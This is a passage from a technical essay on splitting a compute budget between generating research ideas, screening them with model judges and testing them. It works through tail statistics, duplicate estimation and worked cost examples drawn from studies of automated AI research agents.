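Now suppose one idea in a hundred is a breakthrough, with an effect five times the noise in a single run, and the rest have no effect. A hundred ideas have a 63% chance of including at least one breakthrough, compared with 22% for 25 ideas. A single run is nearly always enough to detect an effect that large, so the small tests are almost three times as likely to succeed.

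*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for the value of an experiment when quality is normally distributed and, under certain assumptions about cost, a simple rule for the experiment's size. These models fit safety research only roughly, because a company can often adopt every product change that works, whereas a team looking for one training method may have to discard all but the best.

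### Judging the tail from past scores

A team with records of earlier searches can check which column of the table its own ideas resemble. It repeatedly draws random groups of 25, 50 and 100 past scores and averages the best scores for each group size. If this average rises by less with each doubling, the tail looks normal or bounded. Equal increases suggest an exponential tail, and increases that grow with each doubling suggest a power law.

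The team can use Hill's estimator to approximate the exponent of a power law, which is lower when the tail is fatter. The team takes the top tenth of its results, measured as gains over the untrained model, and divides each by the best result outside that group. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios and divides one by that average to get the estimate. The power law in the table has an exponent of 3.

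This estimate is very uncertain when the sample is small, because only the top few scores are informative about the tail. Its standard error, as a share of the estimate, is about one divided by the square root of the number of scores used. The top tenth of 150 past ideas contains 15 scores, so an estimate of 3 has a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 4.5. Doubling the number of ideas eventually multiplies the best result by 1.6 if the true value is 1.5, but by less than 1.2 if it is 4.5. Cutting the standard error to 10% would take about 1,000 past ideas.

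With 25 ideas, the expected best score is almost the same under the exponential and the power law, so it is hard to tell them apart from one search of that size. With 200 ideas, the expected best scores differ by more than half. A team with fewer than a few hundred scores would do better to calculate its plan under both a normal and a fat tail. If the two plans differ a lot, the team can generate ideas in batches and update the estimate after each batch.

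Noise makes the scores more spread out than the true quality of the ideas. If the variance of scores across ideas is 25 and the variance across repeats of the same idea is 9, the variance of true quality is 16, so its standard deviation is 4, not 5. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use a large set of past experiments to improve the estimate for each one. In the simplest case, where true quality and noise are both normally distributed, an idea that scored 10 points above average in this example is expected to be 6.4 points better than average.

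A benchmark with a maximum score can also hide a fat tail in idea quality. Two methods might both score 98% on a deception benchmark even though one prevents far more deception in practice. Later ideas in a search usually build on earlier ones, so the spread of scores across a whole run reflects the agent's progress as well as the variation between ideas. Comparing ideas from the same stage of a run reduces that problem.

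### Running ideas in large batches

Testing this reasoning on real research ideas requires running many of them. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs them in parallel on GPUs. Its two tasks were to speed up the training of a small language model and to improve a reinforcement learning method for teaching mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neither task concerns safety, but both have clear scores and let the agent propose almost anything.

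On the mathematics task, the starting method scored 48.0%, and the best of 50 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.4%. In longer searches with three models, new algorithms averaged 44.5% to 46.5%, worse than making no change, but the best result of any kind reached 69.4%. The gains therefore came entirely from the highest-scoring ideas.

Some ideas never produced a result. When Sonnet implemented its own mathematics ideas, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. On the normal table, losing half the ideas this way is a loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so using a better programmer can help as much as generating twice as many ideas.

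Si and colleagues also compared independent ideas with a guided search. After the first batch, half of the new ideas in the guided search combined the strengths of earlier successes, and half had to differ from what the model had already tried. The share that had to differ then fell over time. On the training-speed task, they compared three batches of 80 guided ideas from GPT-5 with up to 240 independent ones. The two started about level, but guided search was clearly ahead from the second batch onwards. Feedback improved the ideas the model generated, and the table for independent ideas leaves out this gain.

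Over ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet reached its 69.4% within the first three batches. These models are about a year old, so current ones may level off later.

The agents' scores levelled off even though the task had better solutions. The best agent-designed recipe cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on the public leaderboard took under 2.1 minutes. A forecast based only on the agents' scores would have missed most of the possible gain.

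Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose better ideas by rewarding it according to how well its ideas performed. Its average score on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting failed runs as zero, but its best score did not improve. On the training-speed task, its proposals became less varied, with two simple ideas making up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 by the end.

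Even if all the other proposals differed from one another, the batch fell from 79 distinct ideas to 11. If idea quality is normally distributed, that lowers the expected quality of the best idea from 2.42 to 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The average idea would have to improve by more than 0.8 standard deviations to make up for the lost variety. A team that judges its agent by average idea quality could miss this loss.

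### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Repetition was already severe in earlier models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, showing it the titles of its earlier ideas and asking it not to repeat them. They converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and removed any that were too similar to another. Only about 5% remained, or roughly 200 per topic.

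If idea quality were normally distributed, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would be expected to fall about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.75 for the best of 200. If only 200 of the 4,000 proposals are distinct, the cost of the duplicates depends on whether they are removed before testing. Generating 20 proposals to get one new idea may be cheap, but at $5 a test, testing all 4,000 would cost $20,000, while testing the 200 distinct ones would cost $1,000.

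The models have changed since 2024, but their ideas still lack variety. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) finds that models produce a much narrower range of types of ideas than people do. Reviewers who rate proposals one at a time can easily miss this, because each proposal can look original even when the set as a whole does not.

Better prompting helps somewhat. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which the model looks for analogies between a research problem and problems in other fields. This produced 1.3 times as many unique solutions as the next best method, whereas asking for solutions from other fields still led to similar answers. If idea quality is normally distributed, generating 1.3 times as many ideas, starting from around 100, raises the expected quality of the best one by about 0.1 standard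 deviations. That gain is worthwhile if the prompt takes almost no extra compute, but it wouldn't justify using much more.

Ideas can also be too similar without being duplicates. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) examines eight runs with the same model and starting point. They levelled off at very different scores, and each run's submissions tended to stay within one cluster of similar solutions, an "idea basin". Some runs seem to have used much of their remaining compute to refine a weak approach while others had found a better one.

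This affects whether to use one long run or several short ones. Suppose quality is normally distributed, with half the variance coming from which basin a run falls into and half from differences between ideas within a basin. The best of 200 ideas from one run would then be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best from eight runs of 25 ideas would be about 2.5. The comparison ignores how a long run can improve by using its earlier results, so short runs should still be long enough to use feedback.

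### Counting distinct ideas and deciding when to stop

A team can estimate how much variety is left in its source of ideas from the repetitions in one batch:

1. Group the proposals by how they work. Two proposals count as the same idea if one experiment would settle both.
2. Count the distinct ideas, d, the ideas that appear exactly once, f₁, and the ideas that appear exactly twice, f₂.
3. Divide f₁ by the total number of proposals. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next proposal will be new.
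4. Calculate d + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂). This formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, gives a rough minimum for the number of distinct ideas the source could produce.

Suppose 200 proposals contain 60 distinct ideas, of which 30 appear once and 12 appear twice. The next proposal has a 15% chance of being new, and the source could probably produce at least 98 distinct ideas. Finding the remaining 38 or more will take more and more proposals per new idea, because the common ideas keep coming up.

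The team should stop looking for new ideas when the next one costs more to find and test than it is likely to add. Suppose each proposal costs $0.60 to write and compare with earlier ones, and each test costs $4. If a proposal has a 15% chance of being new, a new idea costs $4 to find and $4 to test, or $8 in total. If a standard deviation is worth $2,000, as before, the 61st distinct idea adds about $13, so the team should continue. If the chance has fallen to 5% by the 75th idea, the next one costs $16 in total and adds about $10, so the team should stop.

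The estimate holds only for the prompt and model that produced the batch. A new prompt, a new paper or a surprising result may lead to ideas that the old estimate didn't account for, so the team should count again after any of these.

Grouping ideas by their wording can also be inaccurate, because ideas that sound alike can use different methods and the same method can be described in different ways. *Fork-and-Flush* groups programs by what they do. Its map matched 85% of judgements about which of two programs was more like a third, compared with 50% for guessing. A team that groups by wording alone should check a sample of pairs by hand.

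### When variety improves the result

Distinct starting points helped Wen and colleagues' agents but not Chen and colleagues'. Wen and colleagues' agents stayed spread across many families of methods, while Chen and colleagues' soon converged wherever they started, which may explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues measured this on jailbreaks, using seven runs with no human idea, seven with one shared idea and seven with five different ideas. They sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of each mix, a measure of how evenly the methods are spread. Expressed as a number of equally common families, the entropy started at 3.7 for teams with five ideas and 2.8 for teams with one shared idea. By the second half of the runs, it was about 1.3 for all three kinds of team. The experiment is good evidence that a varied start isn't enough, but it did not test what would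 happen if the variety lasted.

The agents' default methods may also have differed in quality. Without directions, Wen and colleagues' agents defaulted to self-training, while Chen and colleagues' agents followed the dominant method in the published literature on each failure. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If the literature has already identified a good family of methods, refining it may be more productive than looking elsewhere.

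Chen and colleagues' agents still changed course on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, switching to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it began to score better. Across all ten failures, variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose. This doesn't show that variety is useless, because nobody knows how the same searches would have gone with more variety.

Extra time for exploration may not be enough either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had to explore for 48 hours before writing a paper, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The first agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

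A more direct remedy is to reserve some proposals for new approaches. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* suggests requiring the agent to propose, at regular intervals, a mechanism it has never tried, even if the agent rates it unlikely to work. The suggestion comes from a single run and is untested. But if the quality of proposals is normally distributed, giving up ten of 100 refinements lowers the expected best by only about 0.04 standard deviations, so the ten new mechanisms would only occasionally need to produce a better approach to make up for the loss.

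## Measure how well an agent picks ideas before testing them

An agent with a hundred varied ideas and enough compute to test ten has to decide which ten to run. Having a judge score a proposal often takes much less compute than testing it, so screening could save most of the compute needed to test every idea. But if the judge's scores are unrelated to how well the ideas work, the ten it rates highest will be no better on average than ten chosen at random, and the compute used for screening will be wasted.

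The most useful measure of a judge is the correlation between its scores and the quality of the ideas, because when quality is normally distributed, the gain from testing the ideas it scores highest is proportional to that correlation. Few studies report this correlation, and most instead report pairwise agreement, which is how often the judge picks the same idea from a pair as a reference does, such as an expert's preference or a measured result. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

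### From agreement to correlation

If the judge's scores and the reference scores are jointly normal, the agreement p gives the correlation ρ:

ρ = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

The formula comes from comparing two ideas chosen at random. The judge picks correctly when the difference between its two scores has the same sign as the difference between the two reference scores. These differences have the same correlation, ρ, as the scores themselves. For normal variables, the probability that the signs match is ½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π, and solving for ρ gives the formula.

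| Agreement on random pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 68% | 0.54 |
| 77% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

A judge that agrees 60% of the time is therefore more useful than it sounds. But small errors in measuring agreement become large errors in the correlation. With 100 independent pairs, the 95% range around 60% agreement runs from about 50% to 70%, so the correlation could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.6.

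### Agreement with safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict which safety proposals experts prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 research questions, most of which it had inferred from proposals people wrote for Anthropic's research fellowship. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner.

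The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Researchers from outside that discussion agreed with an estimated 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and the weakest matched about 41%. Under the formula, 77% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, and 60% to about 0.31.

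Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance at judging safety proposals. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The results are therefore better evidence that models judge safety proposals poorly than that one model judges them worse than another.

Both correlations are probably too high for ordinary ideas. The formula applies to random pairs, but Baig and colleagues left out the close pairs, which are the hardest to judge. If an expert's scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of one point, a judge that gets 60% of the widely separated pairs right has a correlation of only about 0.13 with that expert's scores, and a judge that gets 77% right has a correlation of about 0.37. An agent choosing among refinements of one method will mostly face close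 pairs.

One researcher's quick opinion is also a poor way to screen ideas. Before talking to a partner, the experts agreed with one another 53% of the time across all confidence levels. Agreement was clear, at 68%, only for strongly confident judgements made after discussion.

Discussion costs money too. The researchers had about six minutes to judge each proposal alone and four to discuss it. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid outside researchers, a pair of experts would cost $50 per proposal. A test on Chen and colleagues' small models cost $2.70 to $5.40, so testing an idea would have been much cheaper than asking the experts about it. On their 72-billion-parameter model, where a test cost about $320, the discussion might have been worth paying for.

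Baig and colleagues found two biases that a team can easily reduce. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the judge should see each pair in both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though they were instructed not to.

This second bias matters for research agents because an agent usually compares several ideas for the same problem. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' agreement on those 18 pairs by 17 points. That is a very small sample, but removing the question takes no extra work.

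Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more thinking both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time. It rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting. A team should check that more thinking improves its own judge before using a higher effort setting.

### Rejecting flawed proposals

Screening can also remove ideas whose planned experiments could not answer the research question, for instance because they lack a fair comparison. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and removed the results. They labelled 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound based on reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out proposals with scores in between. Twelve models then judged each proposal.

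With an ordinary prompt, the models passed an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt that told them to reject anything not clearly strong, they passed 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. The gap between the two rates was 18 points with the first prompt and 16 with the second, so the stricter prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

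| Screening | Proposals passed | Share of those that are sound | Sound proposals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,099 | 58% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 927 | 63% | 53 |
| Strict prompt | 323 | 72% | 409 |

The strict prompt saves tests but requires generating far more ideas, because it discards almost two thirds of the sound ones. If screening were free, the strict prompt would lower the total cost per sound proposal only when a test costs more than about nine times as much as an idea. Even on Chen and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model, where an idea cost $36 and a test $320, it would barely have broken even.

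The averages also don't show how differently the models responded to the prompts. GPT-5.4 did best with the ordinary prompt, passing 75% of the sound proposals and 35% of the unsound ones, but with the strict prompt it rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 improved overall with the strict prompt. A team should therefore test its prompt wording on ideas with known results before letting the judge reject anything.

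The conference reviewers had seen whole papers, including the results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same information the models had. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still passed 65% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound.

Ranking ideas avoids some of this trouble, because an agent can judge which of two ideas is better without a threshold. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) chose ranking for a similar reason in *AI Research Preference Models*, after finding that language models were unreliable at forecasting absolute scores. But a ranking always puts some idea first, even when none of the ideas is worth testing.

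### From approval to results

Experts may prefer ideas that turn out not to work. In a 2024 study, expert reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had researchers carry out ideas of both kinds in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2026), and the model's advantage disappeared, according to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026). A team that had screened ideas by those ratings would have favoured the model's ideas without getting better results.

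Researchers can train or prompt a judge to predict results directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a purpose-built system that picked the better-performing of two ideas 63.6% of the time, which converts to a correlation of about 0.41. General-purpose models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a system that retrieved relevant papers.

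Current models can do some of this without special training. The five frontier models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) were better at predicting whether a change would help or hurt than at identifying which ideas would have a large effect. All five underestimated large changes. This weakness matters most when idea quality has a fat tail, because the judge may rate the few exceptional ideas only slightly above the rest.

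The same five models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas when the researchers compared each model's errors on its own ideas with the other models' errors on those ideas. So a team can probably use one model both to propose ideas and to judge them, though the model might overlook the same things in both roles.

Scores are easier to predict with the history of the search. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments, and showed them the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. The simplest forecast repeats the last score. Some error is unavoidable because training is random, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how much by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. The latest models' error is about halfway between the simplest forecast's error and this unavoidable error.

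Kanke tested how well agents forecast the results of experiments they had designed themselves. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. Before any experiment ran, the agent set a threshold for each one and stated the probability that the result would pass it. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last. Searches usually run only the top-ranked ideas, which leaves no way to tell how good the rejected ones were.

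Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a pass counts as one and a failure as zero. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192, which is 20% lower than the 0.240 for a forecast that used only the pass rate on the other papers.

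The agents had searched the literature and read the papers' code, but this did not measurably improve their forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five descriptions. The average of all six models' forecasts scored 0.179, slightly better than the agents' score. Agents may still need to read widely to come up with good experiments, but a team that only wants forecasts can get them by giving several models a short prompt.

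A high chance of passing does not make an experiment worth running. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. An agent learns nothing from an experiment whose result it can already predict with certainty, so one that always chose the experiment most likely to pass would spend its budget confirming what it already believed.

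### Choosing among its own experiments

After making its forecasts, each agent in Kanke's study ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Three auditing models ranked the same experiments after seeing the results. The agent's first choice was also the auditors' first choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. If both rankings came from normally distributed scores, a correlation of about 0.44 between the scores would produce that result.

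The agents' rankings may add little to the order in which they thought of the ideas. Choosing the experiment an agent wrote down first was only 3 percentage points worse than choosing the one it ranked highest, with a 95% range from 8 points better to 15 points worse. The agents ranked the first experiment they wrote highest 47% of the time. The experiments written first also tended to be obvious. 61% of them appeared on lists of follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone, compared with 35% of the experiments written fifth.

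The agents' first choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. But the agents knew that all five experiments would run, so they may have put less effort into ranking than an agent whose ranking determines how the money is spent. The auditors were imperfect. Two of the three were models that also took part as agents, and when Kanke had a model plant errors in ten experiments, the auditors caught eight.

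The costs help show whether better ranking would have mattered. Proposing, running and rerunning five experiments cost $15.31 on average for a single agent and $23.93 for a team. The cost of proposing varied about a hundredfold between models, but the cost of running the experiments varied about twofold because the same two models wrote all the experiment code.

Proposing ideas with GPT-6 Luna cost about a hundredth as much as with Claude Fable 5.1. Fable's total bill as a single agent was $25.90, so Luna's five proposals can't have cost much more than $0.26. Nearly all of Luna's $9.10 bill went to running the experiments, at about $1.80 each. When tests are that cheap, a team can run all five ideas and doesn't need to rank them first.

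Spending more on proposals did not reliably help either. For every $100, single agents produced 13 experiments that were sound, valuable and new, and teams produced 11. The differences between models were larger. GPT-6.1 Sol working alone produced 30 per $100, while Claude Fable 5.1 produced 9.

### Screening during a search

Even a modest judge can help when it makes many choices in a row. Foster and colleagues added screening to an agent that repeatedly improves its best solution so far. At each step, the agent wrote 15 possible changes. A judge that could see the scores of earlier solutions compared the changes in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The same 27-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the changes, so any gain came from the procedure, not from a stronger model.

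The tests covered 20 machine learning tasks, each with 24 hours on one H200. Scores ran from zero for the worst result seen to one for the best published result. For comparison, Foster and colleagues also ran every candidate at each step and kept the best, without counting the extra time against the 24 hours.

| How the agent chose among the 15 changes | Average score | Share of the possible gain |
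|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| By reading them | 0.711 | 42% |
| By reading them after small pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| By running them all | 0.748 | 100% |

With either kind of screening, the agent reached the unscreened agent's final score in about 15 hours. At Nebius' price, the nine hours saved would have cost $48.60, so screening by reading is worthwhile if the extra candidates and comparisons cost less than that over the whole run. The pilots used GPU time at every step and slowed the agent at first, so they suit long runs better than short ones, which might end before the pilots made up the lost time.

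### Learning from each result

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known. Jaffe and Sherburn measured one part of it by testing how well models draw conclusions from one experiment and choose the next. They wrote eight new tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being assessed described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent always carried it out, so programming skill had little effect on the comparison. Each run could use an H100 for up to 40 hours and last up to 120 hours in total.

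For a human baseline, 24 experts did the same work with the same coding agent, at least two per task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best attempt on each. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores, since both runs reached it. If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is two. If the model's final score was lower and took 40 hours, and the expert reached that score after ten, the multiplier is a quarter. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn made the comparison through an intermediate model and multiplied the ratios.

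Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide mainly because results varied a lot between the eight tasks. If the multiplier is 2.3, the model would need about 17 GPU hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40.

The multiplier doesn't count the tokens the agent uses to think. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, of which 40 hours of GPU time would account for $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed. Nearly two thirds of the cost was therefore for language models, including the coding agent and the models that monitored it. The human runs cost $9,123 on average, mostly in wages, so the model was much cheaper even with this spending included. But a team comparing two models can't tell from the multiplier alone which would give better results for the same money.

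Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, with a 95% range of 0.86 to 2.18, and its total cost rose by 53%. Based on the published cost ratios, an ordinary run cost roughly $260, so the extra thinking cost about $140 and saved 28% of the GPU time. The GPU savings would cover the extra thinking only if the GPU bill were above $500, about five times what it was.

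The tasks also gave unusually quick feedback, usually in under ten minutes. The scores had little noise and measured exactly what the model was supposed to improve. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts in the comparison still had their scores. But safety researchers often have no clean measure of progress, so the lower figures probably better predict how an agent would do on their problems.

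### Why the results are compatible

A model can beat experts at choosing experiments and still fail to predict which proposals experts prefer, because these studies score different judgements against different standards.

| Study | What the model judges | Standard | Results it has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Which of two safety proposals is better | A confident expert's preference | None |
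| Ho and colleagues | Whether an experiment could answer its question | Reviewers' soundness scores | None |
| Kanke, forecasts | Whether a result will pass a threshold | The measured result | None |
| Kanke, rankings | Which of five experiments is most worthwhile | Auditing models that saw the results | None |
| Foster and colleagues | Which of 15 changes to run next | Final score on the task | Earlier steps |
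| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiment to run next and what to conclude | GPU time an expert needed | Every earlier experiment |

An agent that picks a bad experiment in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks sees a low score and can try something else, so it may do well by learning quickly from feedback even if its first guesses are ordinary. A model choosing between two written proposals gets no such feedback. It may also have to decide which of two problems matters more, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model a fixed problem.

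Baig and colleagues' benchmark contains no results, which is a separate weakness of the expert standard. The 0.31 for Fable 5 and the 0.75 for people are correlations with other experts' preferences, not with whether the research would succeed. If the experts share a mistaken belief about what works, a model that predicted results perfectly would still score badly.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged agents' ideas against the papers researchers later published. Agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to the end of 2025, and their ideas matched papers from 2026 only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. This measures the ideas agents write rather than how well they choose among ideas, so an agent could score badly and still be good at judging a list someone else wrote.

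A team should therefore take its estimate from the study that most resembles its own case. Foster and colleagues' results are the most relevant if the agent is tuning a training method against a benchmark. Baig and colleagues' results are closer if the agent is deciding which safety problem to work on, and they give much less reason to trust the judge.

### Testing the judge on a team's own ideas

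Published figures are only a starting point, because a judge's correlation depends on the ideas it compares. A team can measure its own:

1. Collect ideas for one problem, at a similar stage of development, and put them in random order.
2. Have the judge score each idea from its description, without seeing any results for that idea.
3. Test all the ideas, or a random sample that includes some the judge scored low.
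4. Calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and the results.
5. Repeat the calculation with a free rule in place of the judge, such as the order in which the agent wrote the ideas.

Testing only the ideas the judge scores highest would make the judge look less accurate than it is, because those ideas cover a narrow range of scores. If the true correlation between the judge's scores and the experimental results is 0.5 and the team tests only the top-scoring half, it should expect to measure a correlation of about 0.33.

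Scoring ideas one at a time also gives more information than comparing separate pairs. To measure a correlation of about 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, a team needs roughly 330 scored ideas or 860 independent pairs. With 50 scored ideas, the 95% range is about 0.25 either way, so a team can tell a judge with no ability from a good one only if the good one's correlation would be well above 0.25. Testing those 50 ideas would cost $135 to $270 at Chen and colleagues' prices for small models.

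Old leaderboards can provide the results without new experiments. A typical run by Chen and colleagues produced about 150 scored methods, enough to measure a correlation of 0.3 to within about 0.15. The judge must not have seen those scores, and a model trained after they became public may have been trained on them.

Noise in the tests also lowers the measured correlation. In the earlier example, where true quality accounted for 16 of the 25 points of variance in the scores, the measured correlation would be 0.8 times the true one. A judge with a measured correlation of 0.32 would therefore have a correlation of 0.4 with the ideas' true quality, as the benchmark defines it.

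## Calculate a first split of the budget

Once a team knows roughly how well its judge picks ideas, it can calculate a split of the budget before spending any of it. The other inputs are the total budget, the compute needed to generate an idea, the compute needed to run a test, and the noise in a test. The calculation gives how many ideas to generate, how many to test, and how many times to repeat each test.

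Let B be the budget, excluding any money set aside to confirm the winner. If a team generates N ideas at cost a and tests n of them r times each at cost t, its spending has to satisfy

N × a + n × r × t ≤ B

### The formulas

We assume that idea quality is normally distributed and measure everything in standard deviations of quality. The noise in one test has standard deviation s. The team tests its ideas and adopts the one with the best average score.

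If the team tests every idea, the best average score has an expected value of m(n) × √(1 + s² ÷ r), where m(n) is the expected best of n values, as in the earlier table. Only a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + s² ÷ r) of that score is quality, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives

expected true quality = m(n) ÷ √(1 + s² ÷ r)

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists m(n) for up to 200 ideas. In a spreadsheet, you can approximate m(n) closely enough by halving the formula in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). The halved formula gives the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability (n − 0.375) ÷ (n + 0.25). For 30 to 100 ideas, the result is within about 0.01 of the exact figure.

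Screening changes which ideas reach the tests. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with quality and the team tests the top n of N ideas. Let z be the cut-off score and i the average score of the ideas above it, both in standard deviations. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and i is 1.75. Then

average quality of the shortlist = ρ × i

variance of quality within the shortlist, v = 1 − ρ² × i × (i − z)

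expected true quality of the winner = ρ × i + m(n) × v ÷ √(v + s² ÷ r)

These approximations assume that the shortlist is normally distributed, which is nearly true when the judge is weak, and that the judge's scores play no part in choosing the winner.

Plant breeders have the same problem, because a genetic screen costs much less than a field trial. In *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021) assumed a budget worth 10,000 field plots. A new plant line cost as much as one plot, and a genetic screen as much as two. They searched all the possible splits by computer and found that a genetic screen followed by one round of trials produced more improvement per year than two rounds of trials, even when the screen's accuracy was only 0.1.

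### A $6,000 example

Suppose a team has $6,000. Each idea costs $2, which buys half an hour of an agent's inference at the prices given earlier, and each test costs $60, which buys about 11 hours on an H200. Quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality.

| Plan | Cost | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 96 ideas, all tested once | $5,952 | 1.76 |
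| 49 ideas, all tested twice | $5,978 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 ideas, best 66 tested once | $5,960 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 ideas, best 33 tested twice | $5,960 | 2.28 |

The third plan works out as follows:

1. Generating 1,000 ideas costs $2,000 and leaves enough for 66 tests.
2. The best 66 are the top 6.6%, so z is 1.51 and i is 1.94. The shortlist's average quality is 0.3 × 1.94 = 0.58.
3. The variance of quality within the shortlist is 1 − 0.09 × 1.94 × 0.44 = 0.92.
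4. The expected best of 66 is 2.36, so testing adds 2.36 × 0.92 ÷ √1.92 = 1.57.
5. The total is 0.58 + 1.57 = 2.15.

If the judge's scores are unrelated to quality, this plan falls to 1.67, because the team has spent $2,000 to get 66 random ideas. The plan breaks even with testing 96 ideas once if the correlation between scores and quality is about 0.05, and with testing 49 ideas twice if it is about 0.09. Even the correlation of 0.13 calculated earlier from Baig and colleagues' results is above both, though that figure measures agreement with experts and might be lower for experimental results.

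### The marginal rule

At the best split, an extra dollar would produce the same expected gain whether the team spent it on ideas or on tests. If an extra dollar would do more good in ideas, the team should move money from tests to ideas until the gains are equal.

The next table applies this rule to the two screened plans. An extra $120 can pay for 60 more ideas, a longer shortlist or repeat tests. The figure for repeat tests is the average gain from testing every shortlisted idea once more.

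| Use of an extra $120 | 66 ideas tested once | 33 ideas tested twice |
|---|---|---|
| More ideas | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| A longer shortlist | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| More repeats | 0.008 | 0.006 |

With 66 ideas tested once each, extra money spent on a longer shortlist helps about half as much as the same amount spent on repeating tests. The team should therefore shorten the shortlist and repeat its tests. With 33 ideas tested twice each, the three gains are almost equal, so changing the split further would help little.

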